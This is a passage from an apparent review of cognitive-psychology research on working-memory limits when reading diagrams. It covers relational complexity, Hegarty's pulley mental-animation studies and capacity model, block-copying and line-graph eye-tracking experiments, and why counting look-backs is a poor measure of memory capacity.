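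Robinson and colleagues used brain recordings to try to separate relational complexity from general difficulty. They tested whether patterns of activity were more alike for puzzles with the same number of variables, or for puzzles with similar error rates and response times. In the scanner data, both complexity and difficulty matched activity across most of the brain, but complexity matched it better. In the EEG data, complexity matched activity between about 2.5 and 4.1 seconds after the puzzle appeared, while difficulty matched it only briefly and only in particular frequency bands. However, complexity and difficulty were highly correlated (0.81) because people make more errors on puzzles with more variables, so the findings favour complexity but don't rule out difficulty.

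The label "quaternary" predicts people's accuracy poorly. Du and Sun gave another 220 students statements such as "B < G, G > K, B < K" and asked them to put the letters in order. They classed three-letter problems as ternary and four-letter problems as quaternary. Students averaged 9.7 out of 10 on the ternary problems and 9.5 on the quaternary ones, although the quaternary ones took about 60% longer. As with the eight items that Chalmers and McGonigle discussed, people can add the letters to the order one at a time, so the quaternary label is doubtful here. Across these studies, accuracy on problems that researchers call quaternary ranges from 56% to 95%.

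### Relations that nobody points out

In all these tasks, the question directs people to the relation they need, but readers who explore a graph on their own can miss much simpler relations. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, showed American adults simple bar graphs that each contained something improbable. In one, a child was shorter at age 12 than at age 10. In others, a burger with fries had fewer calories than the burger alone, and a phone battery lasted longer on video calls than on audio calls.

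Participants could study the labels for as long as they liked before the bars appeared. They then had 15 seconds to look at the graph and find at least two interesting patterns. After the graph disappeared, they described what they had seen and wrote down anything that didn't make sense. Boger and Franconeri then asked them directly whether they had noticed the improbable relation. They also asked about another odd relation that was not in the graph, and excluded anyone who claimed to have seen it.

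Each participant saw only one graph, in which the bars for the improbable comparison were either next to each other or further apart. For example, River's heights at 10 and 12 could be side by side, or each could be next to the height of another child, Charlie, at the same age. The table shows the percentage of participants who missed the improbable relation in each layout.

| Graph | Bars | Missed it with the bars apart | Missed it with the bars together |
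|---|---|---|---|
| Phone batteries | 4 | 58% | 32% |
| Restaurant meals | 4 | 54% | 24% |
| Children at 8, 10 and 12 | 6 | 46% | 13% |
| Children at 10 and 12 | 4 | 44% | 0% |

The individual percentages are rough because only 20 to 30 people were recruited for each layout. Boger and Franconeri added the last graph after planning the others and left it out of their main statistical test. But the effect of layout was in the same direction for every graph, and it was highly significant across the three planned ones.

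These failures can't come from a limit of four interacting variables. To see that River shrank, a reader has to compare River's two heights, and most people did so when the bars were together. The reader lacks a reason to make that comparison. Boger and Franconeri point out that four bars allow six comparisons between pairs, plus at least four more general patterns, such as one child being taller on average. They cite a model of vision in which people judge only one such relation at a time. In 15 seconds, readers may never get to the one that matters, especially if the layout leads them to others.

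Noticing a relation and answering a question about it probably have different limits. Readers who are given a question know which variables matter and only have to combine them. Without the question, they also have to choose what to compare, and the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of items. Four items have 6 pairs, and eight have 28. The academics who struggled with four-way interactions knew they were struggling, but someone who never compares River's two heights has no sign of having missed anything.

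The measurements could be somewhat wrong because a person might have noticed the relation and forgotten it before being asked, although a shrinking child should be easy to remember. The study also doesn't show what people would find if they could look for as long as they wanted, as readers of a printed diagram can. In an earlier experiment by Boger and colleagues, 93% of people concentrating on the blue crosses in a scatterplot missed a dinosaur made of green circles when they saw the plot for one second, and 61% missed it when they saw the plot for two and a half seconds.

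### Why there might be a limit

One explanation is that people can process a relation among at most about four variables, because each further variable uses much more of some mental resource. This fits the drops in accuracy between matched problems. The results don't fit a strict cut-off, since many people solve four-way interactions and quaternary puzzles, but Halford, Wilson and Phillips had already described the limit as soft.

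The limit can also shift a little. Before solving the Latin squares, some of Du and Sun's students worked on analogies between distant subjects, such as a furnace burning coal and a stomach digesting food. They scored 63% on quaternary puzzles, against 59% for students who had worked on closer analogies or on other word problems. They had no such advantage on the easier puzzles. With the bar graphs, students who had completed distant analogies themselves solved four-way problems faster (60 seconds against 70), but no more accurately, than those who had only judged ready-made ones. A short warm-up is unlikely to increase anyone's mental capacity, so these tasks probably measure, in part, how people approach them.

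Oberauer's proposal about temporary links, or bindings, offers another explanation. To understand that a mountain is larger than a molehill, a person has to bind "mountain" to the larger role and "molehill" to the smaller one, as *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* (2022) explains. A relation among four variables needs four such bindings. If people can maintain only a few bindings at a time, they will have trouble with relations among many variables, even if there is no separate limit on the number of variables.

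Oberauer tested the proposal with lists of two to eight words, which appeared one by one in a row of frames. Participants then saw a set of words, usually a mix of list words and new ones, and picked the one that had appeared in a particular frame. They made more errors with longer lists, nearly always by choosing a list word from the wrong frame, because they remembered the words but had lost track of their positions.

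In *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, Cowan (2022) reanalysed the data and found that memory for the words suffered too. Cowan focused on the experiment that reused the same 16 words, so that participants had to remember which ones were in the current list. When participants had to type the answer, they gave a word from the wrong place 4% of the time for four-word lists and 32% of the time for eight-word lists. They gave a word that wasn't in the list 3% and 13% of the time, respectively. From other trials in that experiment, Cowan estimated that people remembered about 6.4 words from a list of eight.

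Most of the added errors are still confusions about position, so Oberauer's main finding holds. Cowan's correction is also smaller than it looks. Cowan treats remembering that a word was in the current list as another binding, between the word and the trial, so the disagreement is about which bindings have a limit.

Another possible explanation is interference, in which items held in mind at the same time disrupt one another. Oberauer and colleagues compared this explanation with two others. They rejected the idea that memories fade with time unless people rehearse them as untenable, at least for words. They considered it possible that memories share a limited resource, but found this hard to reconcile with several findings. They thought interference explained the evidence best, though it also had difficulties.

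Interference could plausibly explain the trouble with four-way interactions. In a graph of such an interaction, the label for each bar, such as "fresh, iced, rich carrot cake", differs by one word from the labels of four other bars, compared with three in a graph of a three-way interaction. Adding a variable therefore also makes the bars easier to confuse, even when their total number stays the same.

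Bindings also complicate the comparison between matched problems. A reader can finish one three-way interaction before starting another, so two of them never require as many bindings at once as a single four-way interaction. A limit on variables, a limit on bindings and interference would therefore all make the four-way problem harder. Computer simulations don't show which explanation is right either. Turcas (2023), in *Modelling the Effects of Working Memory Demands on Accuracy Rates*, built four models of people reasoning about relations and reproduced the fall in accuracy on more complex problems by having the models lose information or retrieve the wrong information. Memory errors could be enough to produce the pattern, but the simulations don't show that they do so in people.

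Experiments could tell these explanations apart by varying how similar the labels are while keeping the number of variables the same, or by recording which wrong answers people choose. Someone who has lost a binding should tend to give a real value the wrong role, for example by attributing the stronger preference to chocolate instead of carrot. If interference causes most of the errors, designers should be able to make a difficult junction easier to understand by using more distinctive names and colours. If the main cause is the number of variables, clearer labels will help much less, and designers will have to divide the junction into smaller steps.

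## Holding intermediate results along a causal chain

The drawback of dividing a difficult junction into smaller steps is that the reader has to keep track of the intermediate results. The psychologist Mary Hegarty and colleagues studied how people do this with drawings of pulleys. They use the term "mental animation" for working out from a still drawing how a machine's parts would move.

### One pulley at a time

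Suppose a rope runs over an upper pulley and then under a lower one, and somebody pulls its free end down. A person can work out which way the lower pulley turns by starting at the free end. The pull moves the rope to the right over the upper pulley, so that pulley turns clockwise. The rope between the pulleys therefore moves up, which draws rope to the right under the lower pulley and turns that pulley counterclockwise.

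The parts of a real machine all move at once, but people seem to work out their motion one part at a time. *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004) reviews a 1992 experiment by Hegarty with a system of three pulleys. People took longer to work out the motion of the middle pulley than of the upper one, and longer still for the lower one. If they had pictured the whole machine running and then inspected the pulley in question, all three should have taken about equally long. Their eye movements followed the same order. When asked about the middle pulley, they looked at it and at the upper rope and pulley, but not at the parts further along.

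Hegarty concluded that people mentally animate a machine one part at a time. They work out how one part moves, use that to work out how the part touching it moves, and so on until they reach the part in question. In this process, called segmentation, each part's motion is an intermediate result. Munoz Rubke and colleagues (2025) still give this as the accepted account in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*.

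People can also reason against the causal order, inferring the motion of an earlier part from that of a later one. Participants in the 1992 study found this harder than reasoning forwards, which they preferred when they could. Someone who works back from the last box of a diagram towards the causes may have the same trouble, though arrowheads, which a pulley drawing lacks, might help.

### Errors late in the chain

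Hegarty and Sims (1994), in *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, asked who makes mistakes on this task and where in the causal chain they make them. They chose students who had scored high or low on a paper-folding test, in which people imagine a series of folds in a sheet of paper. The students saw a pulley system and judged whether a sentence such as "The upper left pulley turns counterclockwise" was true. The pulley named in the sentence could be near the beginning, middle or end of the chain.

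The table covers the three experiments, which all used the same two pulley systems. The errors are from students with low paper-folding scores, and the times are averages for both groups.

| Experiment | Pulley system | Errors: beginning | Errors: middle | Errors: end | Time: beginning | Time: middle | Time: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (33 students) | 1 | 2% | 8% | 42% | 7.1 s | 8.7 s | 11.1 s |
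| 1 | 2 | 2% | 22% | 31% | 7.1 s | 8.6 s | 10.8 s |
| 2 (20 students) | 1 | 6% | 6% | 35% | 7.3 s | 7.8 s | 10.0 s |
| 2 | 2 | 1% | 9% | 28% | 7.3 s | 8.8 s | 10.5 s |
| 3 (41 students) | 1 | 6% | 20% | 26% | 5.0 s | 6.8 s | 8.5 s |
| 3 | 2 | 6% | 19% | 37% | 4.9 s | 6.4 s | 9.6 s |

An error rate of 42% is not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Students with high paper-folding scores were wrong only about 3%, 5% and 8% of the time in the three experiments, and their error rates did not rise significantly towards the end of the chain.

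The extra time and errors for parts at the end of the chain come mainly from working out the motion, rather than from finding those parts in the drawing. Hegarty and Sims checked this by including sentences that didn't describe motion, such as "The lower pulley is attached to the weight". For the first pulley system, students took 5.1, 4.9 and 5.5 seconds to judge these sentences at the beginning, middle and end of the chain, and they made very few errors.

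The two groups took about equally long, and in the second experiment an eye tracker showed that they also divided their time in the same way. Both groups looked longer at the parts before the pulley in question when it was further along the chain. They spent less than 7% of their time on the diagram looking at parts after it. Those glances don't quite fit the piecemeal account. Students may sometimes have worked backwards from the end, but they may also have been orienting themselves, or the eye tracker may have been slightly inaccurate. The students with high scores apparently went through the same steps in the same order as the others, and got them right.

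Hegarty and Sims give two possible explanations for why the others go wrong late in the chain. These students may have some chance of a slip at every link, so that errors become more likely as the chain gets longer, or they may run out of memory for the motions they have already worked out. If the chance of a slip is the same at every link, errors should rise fairly steadily, whereas if memory fills up, they should be rare at first and then jump. The table shows both patterns. Errors on the first pulley system jumped from 8% to 42% in Experiment 1 and from 6% to 35% in Experiment 2, but in Experiment 3 they had already reached 20% by the middle and then rose only to 26%. Hegarty and Sims suspect that nobody can fully separate the two explanations, because storing information and working on it may compete for the same mental resources.

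### Dots, letters and pulleys

If people store something while they mentally animate a machine, giving them something else to remember should interfere. Sims and Hegarty (1997) used this interference in *Mental animation in the visuospatial sketchpad* to find out what kind of memory the task uses. Many psychologists think working memory has one store for words and another, the visuospatial sketchpad, for places and shapes.

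In the first experiment, 20 students memorised the positions of three dots in a four-by-four grid, and another 20 memorised six letters. When they had to recognise the dots or letters straight away, both groups were wrong about 4% of the time. When they had to solve a pulley problem before the recognition test, errors rose by 11.7 percentage points for the dots and 3.5 points for the letters.

Sims and Hegarty ran a second experiment, again with 40 students, to test whether dots are simply easier to forget than letters, whatever a person does in between. Some of the intervening problems were now verbal. For example, students had to decide whether "A is preceded by B" correctly describes the sequence AB. These problems took about as long as the pulley problems (3.5 seconds against 3.2). Pulley problems impaired memory for dots more than verbal problems did, and the reverse was true for letters.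 So the explanation can't just be that dots are easier to forget, and solving pulley problems seems to require the store for places and shapes.

The evidence for interference in the opposite direction is weaker. In the first experiment, students who were remembering dots made more errors on the pulley problems than students who were remembering letters, but the effect fell short of Sims and Hegarty's strict statistical threshold. In the second experiment, the gap was only 2.1 percentage points (9.2% against 7.1%), and the students remembering dots also did slightly worse on the verbal problems. Sims and Hegarty suggest that the students in the second experiment gave the pulleys priority over the dots. They made more errors on the dots than the students in the first experiment (23% against 16%) and fewer on the pulleys (9% against 13%).

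Problems about the end of the chain did not cause the most errors in remembering the dots, as they should have if each further link added to the memory load. In the first experiment, the position of the pulley had no significant effect on how often students misremembered the dots, and in the second, problems about the middle pulley caused the most errors. Sims and Hegarty think this may be because the middle pulley has more connections to other parts and so takes more memory to represent. They also mention that the problems about the middle pulley may have happened to come with harder dot patterns. If their main explanation is right, the load depended more on how many parts met at one place than on how many steps came before it.

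### A computer model with a limited memory

In *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, Hegarty later made the memory explanation precise with a computer model built from if-then rules. Some rules read a part of the machine from the drawing into memory, and others work out how a part moves from the motion of a part that touches it. The rules are meant to capture two limits: a person can mentally animate a part only from its neighbour, and can animate only a few parts at a time. They are not meant to describe thinking literally, since people may picture each movement instead of applying a rule.

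The machine has eight parts: two pulleys, a weight, and a rope that the model treats as five strands because its sections move differently. Pulling strand 1 moves strand 2 over pulley 1, which turns the pulley and moves strand 3. Strand 3 leads down to strand 4, which runs under pulley 2 and moves both that pulley and strand 5. Pulley 2 then lifts the weight. The model reads in a part on one cycle and computes its motion on the next. It can process two parts at once if both touch a part whose motion it has already computed. With unlimited memory, it finishes in 12 cycles.

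Each part in memory has an activation between 0 and 1, and a rule can use a part only if its activation is at least 0.5. Hegarty limited the memory by capping the total activation. With a cap of three, the program halts at cycle 8 without reaching the weight, but with a cap of four it finishes. The table shows how the load builds up. Its last column, counted for this report from the connections in the drawing, gives the number of parts the program must keep in memory if it erases each one as soon as it can.

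| Cycles | Parts the program reads in and then animates | Parts in memory if it erases nothing | Activation of strand 1 with a cap of four | Parts in memory if it erases what it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Strand 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–4 | Strand 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5–6 | Strand 3, pulley 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7–8 | Strand 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 9–10 | Strand 5, pulley 2 | 7 | 0.53 | 3 |
| 11–12 | Weight | 8 | 0.43 | 2 |

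Hegarty's published activations fit a simple rule. Each new part enters at 1, and then all activations in memory shrink by the same proportion until their total is back at the cap. On cycle 9, for example, the program has five parts at 0.8, for a total of 4, and reads in two more at 1. The total would be 6, so each activation shrinks to four sixths of its value. The old parts fall to 0.53 and the new ones to 0.67. The program can still, though barely, use strand 4 to work out how pulley 2 moves.

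The same arithmetic with a cap of three shows why the late steps fail first. The program has to take in a pulley and a strand together twice, on cycles 5 and 9. On cycle 5, only two parts are already in memory, and strand 2, which the next inference depends on, falls only to 0.75. On cycle 9, the memory is already full, and strand 4 falls from 0.75 to 0.45. This is below the threshold, so the program can't use strand 4 to animate anything else. The last motion it can work out is that of strand 4 on cycle 8, where Hegarty reports that it halts. The step on cycle 9 is no more complicated than the one on cycle 5, but it fails because of the earlier items still in memory.

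If this arithmetic is right, the program could handle any number of parts, as long as they came one at a time. With a cap of three, each new part would settle at 0.75 and then fall to 0.56 when the next one arrived, which is still high enough for the program to use it. Older parts would fade, but by then the program would no longer need them.

The model reproduces the pattern in the students' results, in which low capacity leads to errors late in the chain without slowing the earlier steps. It is not evidence that the human limit is four, because Hegarty chose the threshold of 0.5. By the same arithmetic, the program could finish with a cap of three if the threshold were 0.4.

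### Forgetting the right things

Hegarty then gave the program three more rules, which erase a part from memory once the program has worked out its motion and no connected part still has to be animated. These rules helped the program as much as a larger memory did, letting it finish with a cap of three parts. The cap is enough because the program never needs more than three of the machine's eight parts at once, as the last column of the table shows.

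This suggests another way the two groups of students might have differed. Those with high paper-folding scores may have more room in memory, or they may be better at discarding results they no longer need. Hegarty thinks both are true.

*Relational Integration in Working Memory* (Bateman, 2020), a thesis with five studies, adds some support for the idea that dropping earlier results matters. Its tasks include solving chains of arithmetic and keeping track of a series of swaps. Bateman concludes that the best predictor of success on tasks of this kind is the ability to form, maintain and dissolve several bindings between items. This ability also predicted scores on abstract reasoning tests better than standard memory tasks did alone. But these findings are correlations between people's abilities, so they don't show that a reader who drops each result at the right moment can follow a longer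 chain. An experiment to test that would have to control when people drop results.

The program uses the connections to determine when it no longer needs a part, but a reader has to work this out and can get it wrong. In the Dallas diagram, a reader who has gone from "Dallas" to "Texas" might think they no longer need "Dallas". But the model also used a shortcut alongside the route through Texas, and a reader who has forgotten "Dallas" is likely to miss it. Erasing doesn't help at all where five branches meet and the outcome depends on how they combine, because the reader needs all five results at the end.

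### Storage load and the number of variables

Hegarty's model has a single pool of activation for storing parts and working on them. If people's memory works the same way, storing more should hurt performance most when the current step is already demanding. Researchers tested this with 84 university students and a puzzle based on the Greco-Latin square, a grid that combines two Latin squares so that every cell holds a pair of symbols and no pair appears twice. They independently varied how many variables the students had to relate and how much they had to store.

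Puzzles were harder and took longer to solve when they had more variables, and also when people had to store more in memory. The two effects on difficulty were roughly additive, and the researchers found no sign that either factor increased the other's effect. They concluded that, over the range they tested, processing and storage are largely independent capacities.

This fits Halford, Phillips and Wilson's suggestion of two separate limits better than it fits a shared pool. But failing to find an interaction is weaker evidence than finding one, and a shared pool might produce an interaction only under heavier loads. The program with a cap of four, for example, runs well until its memory is full. Having to remember an extra result can also leave accuracy almost unchanged, as in Du and Sun's two-step Latin squares.

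The Greco-Latin result means that there are two separate ways to make a difficult diagram easier to read. Reducing what the reader has to remember should help, and so should simplifying the hardest junction, even if only one of these changes is made.

### From pulleys to arrows

Sims and Hegarty mention earlier work in which people also mentally animated other machines one part at a time, including gears, levers and more complicated systems. An arrow between two boxes is different, though, because the diagram shows no moving parts.

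People who think about machines seem to picture the movement. In an experiment by Schwartz and Black, described in Hegarty's review, people judged whether a knob on one gear would fit into a groove on the next, and they took longer the further the gears had to turn. People can also draw on physical knowledge that they can't put into words. When Schwartz and Black asked at what angle water would pour out of a wide glass and a narrow one, people did very badly, but they were almost always right when they closed their eyes and tilted an empty glass until the imagined water would pour. Nobody has this kind of physical experience with features in a neural network. Even with gears, people didn't rely on pictured movement when the drawing was schematic rather than realistic, and a node-link diagram is about as schematic as a drawing can be.

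So memory for places and shapes may matter less for node-link diagrams than for pulleys. Readers could put much of what they learn into words, such as "this branch pushes towards some capital", and their verbal memory might then fill up first. Words played some part even with the pulleys. In Hegarty and Sims's third experiment, students with smaller vocabularies made more errors when checking a sentence. The link was weaker and not significant when they only had to check an arrow drawn on a pulley.

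A chain can also have a rule that makes the intermediate results unnecessary. People who solve several problems about a row of gears begin by imagining each gear turning, often with hand movements, and then notice that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions. After that, they only need to know that every other gear turns the same way. Once people can use this rule, their success depends less on spatial ability and somewhat more on verbal ability. A similar rule works for arrows that raise or lower the next box: the first box raises the last if the number of "lowers" arrows is even. These rules work because every link either preserves or reverses the direction of change. They wouldn't help with the step from "Texas" to "Austin", where the reader has to know what the boxes stand for.

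People can't animate some machines part by part, and Hegarty reports an especially strong relation with spatial ability for these. Three gears that all touch one another are a simple example, though not one of Hegarty's, of how piecemeal reasoning can go wrong. If the first turns clockwise, the second turns counterclockwise and the third clockwise. Each step is correct, but the third gear also touches the first, and two touching gears can't turn the same way, so the machine is jammed. A reader who follows the chain from the first gear to the third and stops there won't discover this. A food web or any other diagram with loops can cause the same error, because the last link changes what the reader concluded about the first.

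### Writing results on the diagram

A reader who can't keep an intermediate result in mind can write it down. On a drawing of a machine, for example, the reader can draw an arrow on each part to show which way it moves. Hegarty and Steinhoff (1997) let some people make notes on the diagrams while they solved mental-animation problems. Only about half did. Among people with low spatial ability, those who made notes made fewer errors than those who didn't.

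The memory explanation predicts this, but people chose whether to make notes. Those who did may have been more careful, or more aware that they were losing track, and might have done better even without notes. A fairer comparison would assign people at random to make notes or not.

*Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning Driven by the Storage of Partial Solutions?*, a pilot study published in 2017, comes closer to isolating the effect of storage, though with a different task. In matrix problems, people work out the missing figure in a grid whose figures change according to hidden rules. Each problem in this study had three rules. People solved about 29 of 42 rules (69%) on average when they could record their partial solutions, and about 26 (62%) when they could not, which the researchers describe as a weak effect. People's storage capacity contributed about as much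 to their scores in both versions. If capacity mattered mainly because people had to store partial solutions, it should have mattered less when they could record them. The researchers suggest that three partial solutions may not have been enough to strain anyone's memory.

Notes should help more when readers have more results to remember, as in the diagram where five branches meet at one box. A word written beside each branch would preserve its result, but readers would still have to work out what the results mean together.

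## Why readers look back at the diagram

Readers who don't write a result down can look at the diagram again. Eye trackers make these returns easy to count, but it is much harder to know why a reader looked back. Experiments with graphs and copying tasks suggest that people often do it when they could have remembered, so the number of returns may be a poor measure of how much a reader can hold in working memory.

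### Reading a value from a line graph

In *A Model of the Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Graph Comprehension*, Carpenter and Shah (1998) recorded people's eye movements while they interpreted line graphs and answered questions about them. In their model, the reader recognises a visual pattern, such as a rising line, works out what quantity or trend it represents, and connects that meaning to the things named in the labels and title. In *Theories and Models in Graph Comprehension*, Fox (2023) describes how readers repeated this cycle, taking in one piece of the graph at a time until they had finished the task.

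On this account, readers may return to the labels without having forgotten anything. After interpreting one line, a reader goes back to find out what the next line stands for, which they haven't needed to know until now. The eye tracker records a second visit to the same region, although the reader is looking for new information.

In *Modeling the Effect of Task and Graphical Representation on Response Latency*, Peebles and Cheng (2003) used questions simple enough that they could work out the shortest path for the eyes in advance. Their graphs showed British oil and gas production over ten years, and each question had three parts, as in "gas = 2, oil = ?". To answer this on an ordinary line graph, a person finds 2 on the vertical axis, moves across to the gas line, goes up or down to the oil line at the same year, and reads its value off the axis. Forty-four students answered 120 such questions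 each, and four more did so while an eye tracker recorded them.

Depending on the graph and the kind of question, these four readers shifted their gaze between parts of the display 7.7 to 8.9 times on average, when 4 or 5 shifts would have been enough. In 62.7% of trials they looked at the question again after turning to the graph, usually once (48.0% of trials), sometimes twice (11.9%) and rarely more (2.8%). In 31% of trials they made an extra return to an axis. Most returns to an axis seem to have been checks, in which the person found a value on the axis, moved to the matching point on the line, and glanced back to make sure the two were level.

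The returns to the question are harder to explain, because three short items should fit easily into working memory. Peebles and Cheng (2002) attributed these returns to forgetting alone in *Extending task analytic models of graph-based reasoning*, an earlier analysis, apparently of the same recordings. They assumed that people who looked back once had forgotten which quantity to find, and that those who looked back twice had also forgotten the value given in the question. On that assumption, people remembered the name of the given quantity 97% of the time and its value 85% of the time, but the quantity they had to find only 37% of the time.

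These percentages are just the counts of looks back in another form. People didn't look back in 37.1% of trials, which gives the 37%, and adding the 48.0% of trials with one look back gives the 85%. So the percentages can't be evidence that anyone forgot anything. Taken literally, they would mean that people usually forgot one of three short items within about two seconds, since on trials with one look back, people had looked at the graph for only 1.7 seconds before returning to the question.

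By 2003, Peebles and Cheng had a second explanation. The recordings showed that people sometimes skipped the quantity they had to find, located the given value on the graph, and then went back to read the part they had skipped. Someone who splits the problem this way looks at the question twice without forgetting any of it. The two explanations may be connected, since people could have learned to postpone reading an item because they kept forgetting it. Peebles and Cheng don't report how many returns were of each kind.

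The researchers also built computer models of the task in ACT-R/PM, a general simulation of thinking, seeing and moving. Items in the program's memory fade, and when it can't retrieve one, it reads the question again. In the 2002 version, which relied on fading alone, the program reread the quantity it had to find 314 times in 600 trials and the given value 59 times. Rereading one item tended to lead to rereading the other, which kept fading in the meantime. The program's rereading resembles people's closely enough to show that forgetting could produce the human pattern.

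The 2003 version gives weaker support for forgetting as the explanation. With the usual setting for learning and decay (0.5), the program reread the question so often that it answered too slowly, so Peebles and Cheng raised the setting to 0.93 to match people's response times. They also let the program postpone part of the question. They print two examples in which the program's path closely resembles a person's, and in both the program is reading the last item for the first time.

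### Copying a pattern of blocks

Postponement is easier to see in a task where people need different facts at different moments. In *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen as quickly as possible. One area of the screen showed the pattern, and people used the mouse to move loose blocks from a second area into a third, where they built their copy. Someone who memorised two blocks at a time could have copied the pattern by looking at it four times, but people sometimes looked as many as 18 times.

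In the most common sequence, the person looked at the model, picked up a block, looked at the model again, and put the block down. The first look was presumably for the block's colour and the second for its position. The table shows this sequence and three others.

| Sequence for one block | What the person already remembered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Look, pick up, look, place | Nothing | 3.0 s |
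| Pick up, look, place | Colour | 2.5 s |
| Look, pick up, place | Position | 2.0 s |
| Pick up, place | Colour and position | 1.5 s |

All seven people in the main experiment used the first sequence most often, although it is the slowest and they were trying to be quick. Pelz found the same preference with real blocks and up to 20 people. Ballard and colleagues conclude that using memory itself takes effort, which people avoid by looking again.

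The table makes remembering look faster than it was, because the times leave out any time a person spent memorising the block during an earlier look. People also placed blocks from memory mainly at the end, when only one or two were left.

Ballard and colleagues tested whether people needed all these looks by moving the model and the copy 70 degrees apart, so that each look took more effort. The average fell from 1.3 looks per block to 1.0. If people's memory had already been full, they couldn't have compensated by remembering more, so at least some of the earlier looks must have been optional.

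The extra looks could still have been checks. People might have glanced at the model while waiting for the slower hand to catch up, or because they didn't trust their memory. Ballard and colleagues reject both ideas, partly because people looked only 0.7 times per block when all the blocks were the same colour. This argument isn't decisive, because with one colour there is only the position to look up, and a pattern that is easier to remember also needs less checking. Their other argument is better. People who distrusted their memory should have looked more often when the model was further away, because they had to remember for longer, but they looked less.

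They also tested directly whether people had stored the colours. While a person's eyes were moving towards the model, the computer sometimes changed the colour of a block that the person hadn't copied yet. If the next block to be copied changed before the person had picked up a matching one, they looked at the model for only about 50 milliseconds longer than usual, even though they had already looked at it several times. If it changed after the pickup, they looked for 129 milliseconds longer. Even then, people usually didn't notice the change, and instead copied a neighbouring block of the colour they were holding.

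This suggests that people stored a colour only when they were about to use it, in which case they didn't look before each pickup because they had forgotten the colour. But the data come from only three people, and there was still an increase of 50 milliseconds, so people may have stored some of the colours earlier.

### When looking takes more effort

Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021), in *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*, repeated the copying task in virtual reality, where they could make looking at the model take much more effort. Twenty-four people copied arrangements of eight unfamiliar objects. The model was in line with the workspace or at an angle of 45, 90 or 135 degrees to it. At 135 degrees, people had to turn most of the way round to see it.

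The researchers counted how many features people used between looks at the model. Each object had two features, its identity and its location. A person who picked up the right object but looked at the model again before placing it had used one feature. A person who placed the object before looking again had used two, and someone who copied two objects between looks had used four.

The average number of features people used rose steadily with the model's angle, from about one to about two. With the model straight ahead, they used a single feature 60% of the time. At 135 degrees, they did so less than 30% of the time and most often used two. They used four features about 1% of the time in the easiest position and 10% in the hardest.

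Even two features is well below the usual estimates of working memory capacity. Draschkow and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that moving may disrupt memory and that planning the movements may use some of its capacity. But people used more features when they had to turn further, and they should have used fewer if disruption were the main reason. They could therefore hold more than the single feature they relied on in the easiest position.

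People also looked at the model for longer before trials in which they used more features. This suggests that they were taking in more information before those trials, as well as checking less. The feature count alone can't show this, because someone who doesn't know an object's location and someone who knows it but checks will both look before placing the object and score one feature.

Using more features at a time made people faster overall, even counting the extra time spent memorising them, but the benefit levelled off after about two or three. So relying on one feature at a time wasn't the quickest strategy. People may prefer looking again to the effort of remembering, or may not realise how much time they are losing. It is very unlikely that they were trying to avoid mistakes no matter how long it took, since fewer than 3% of the copying sequences contained an error.

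Delays have a similar effect to distance. *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability* (Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies consistently found that people rely more on memory when they have to wait to see the model. People in those studies always knew how long the wait would be, so Hoogerbrugge and colleagues hid the model intermittently to make the wait harder to predict. They concluded that people put off memorizing information until the last moment only if it is constantly available.

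People can still prefer to look back at a picture after a lot of practice. In *Persistent resampling of external information despite 25 repetitions* (Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues, 2024), people searched for the same targets repeatedly and kept looking back at pictures of them. A working memory too small for the task probably doesn't explain all these looks, since so many repetitions also gave people the chance to learn the targets permanently.

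Looking back can still be useful. *Don't hide the instruction manual* compared searches in which people could look at the targets again with searches in which they couldn't. Being able to look again made people faster and more accurate in every condition except the easiest, which had one fairly simple target, and it helped more as the search became harder. We would expect this pattern if memory is limited. People also spent less time on their first look when they knew they could look again, so they were relying on the second look from the start.

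### Why the number of looks doesn't measure capacity

Someone reading the Dallas diagram follows the branch that starts at "capital", then works through "Dallas" and "Texas", and looks back at "say a capital" just before the final box. The same eye movement could happen for different reasons. The reader may have concluded earlier that the branch pushes towards some capital, and since forgotten this. They may have only glanced at the branch, planning to read it when they needed it. They may remember the conclusion but want to make sure. Or they may be able to recall it with a little effort, but find it quicker to look.

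The number of times a reader looks back is no more informative. In the diagram where five branches meet, a reader might look back four times to check four results they remember or to look up four they have forgotten. Another reader might not look back at all, because they have forgotten that one of the branches exists. The looks at earlier parts of the chain in Hegarty's pulley experiments are ambiguous in the same way.

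Differences in how often readers look back are also hard to interpret, because some people may habitually store more than others. If one reader looks back twice as often as another, the reason could be a smaller working memory or just a different habit. *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* pools three virtual-reality copying studies, with 220 people in total, to examine such habits.

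Experimenters can tell the explanations apart by changing what the reader can see or has to remember. The table lists the main ways to do this for an intermediate result in a diagram.

| What the experimenter does | What the outcome would suggest |
|---|---|
| Hides the diagram without warning, just as the reader starts to look back, and asks for the result | A correct answer means that the reader was checking or found it easier to look. A wrong one means that the result was lost or never stored. |
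| Hides it without warning at different times after the first look | If answers are right at first and get worse, readers are losing the result. If they are wrong from the start, readers never stored it. |
| Tells readers in advance that they will see the diagram only once | If they study it for longer and then answer correctly, they could have stored the result all along. |
| Adds a delay before each look | If readers look less often and are just as accurate, they didn't need the extra looks. |
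| Gives readers something else to remember, such as six letters | If they look back more often, the looks depend partly on how much room they have in memory. |

The experimenter can use the first two only occasionally, because readers who expect the diagram to vanish start to memorise it. The colour changes in the block-copying task avoided this problem because people seldom noticed them.

The last option, adding a memory load, is the least conclusive. More looks under load could mean that the letters displaced the intermediate result. But the load also makes storing that result more tiring, so readers might look more often to avoid the effort, even if they still had room in working memory. To separate these explanations, the experimenter would have to combine the load with a delay before each look or with hiding the diagram. If readers under load still look back often despite the delay,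 and make mistakes when they can't look, lack of room is the more likely reason.

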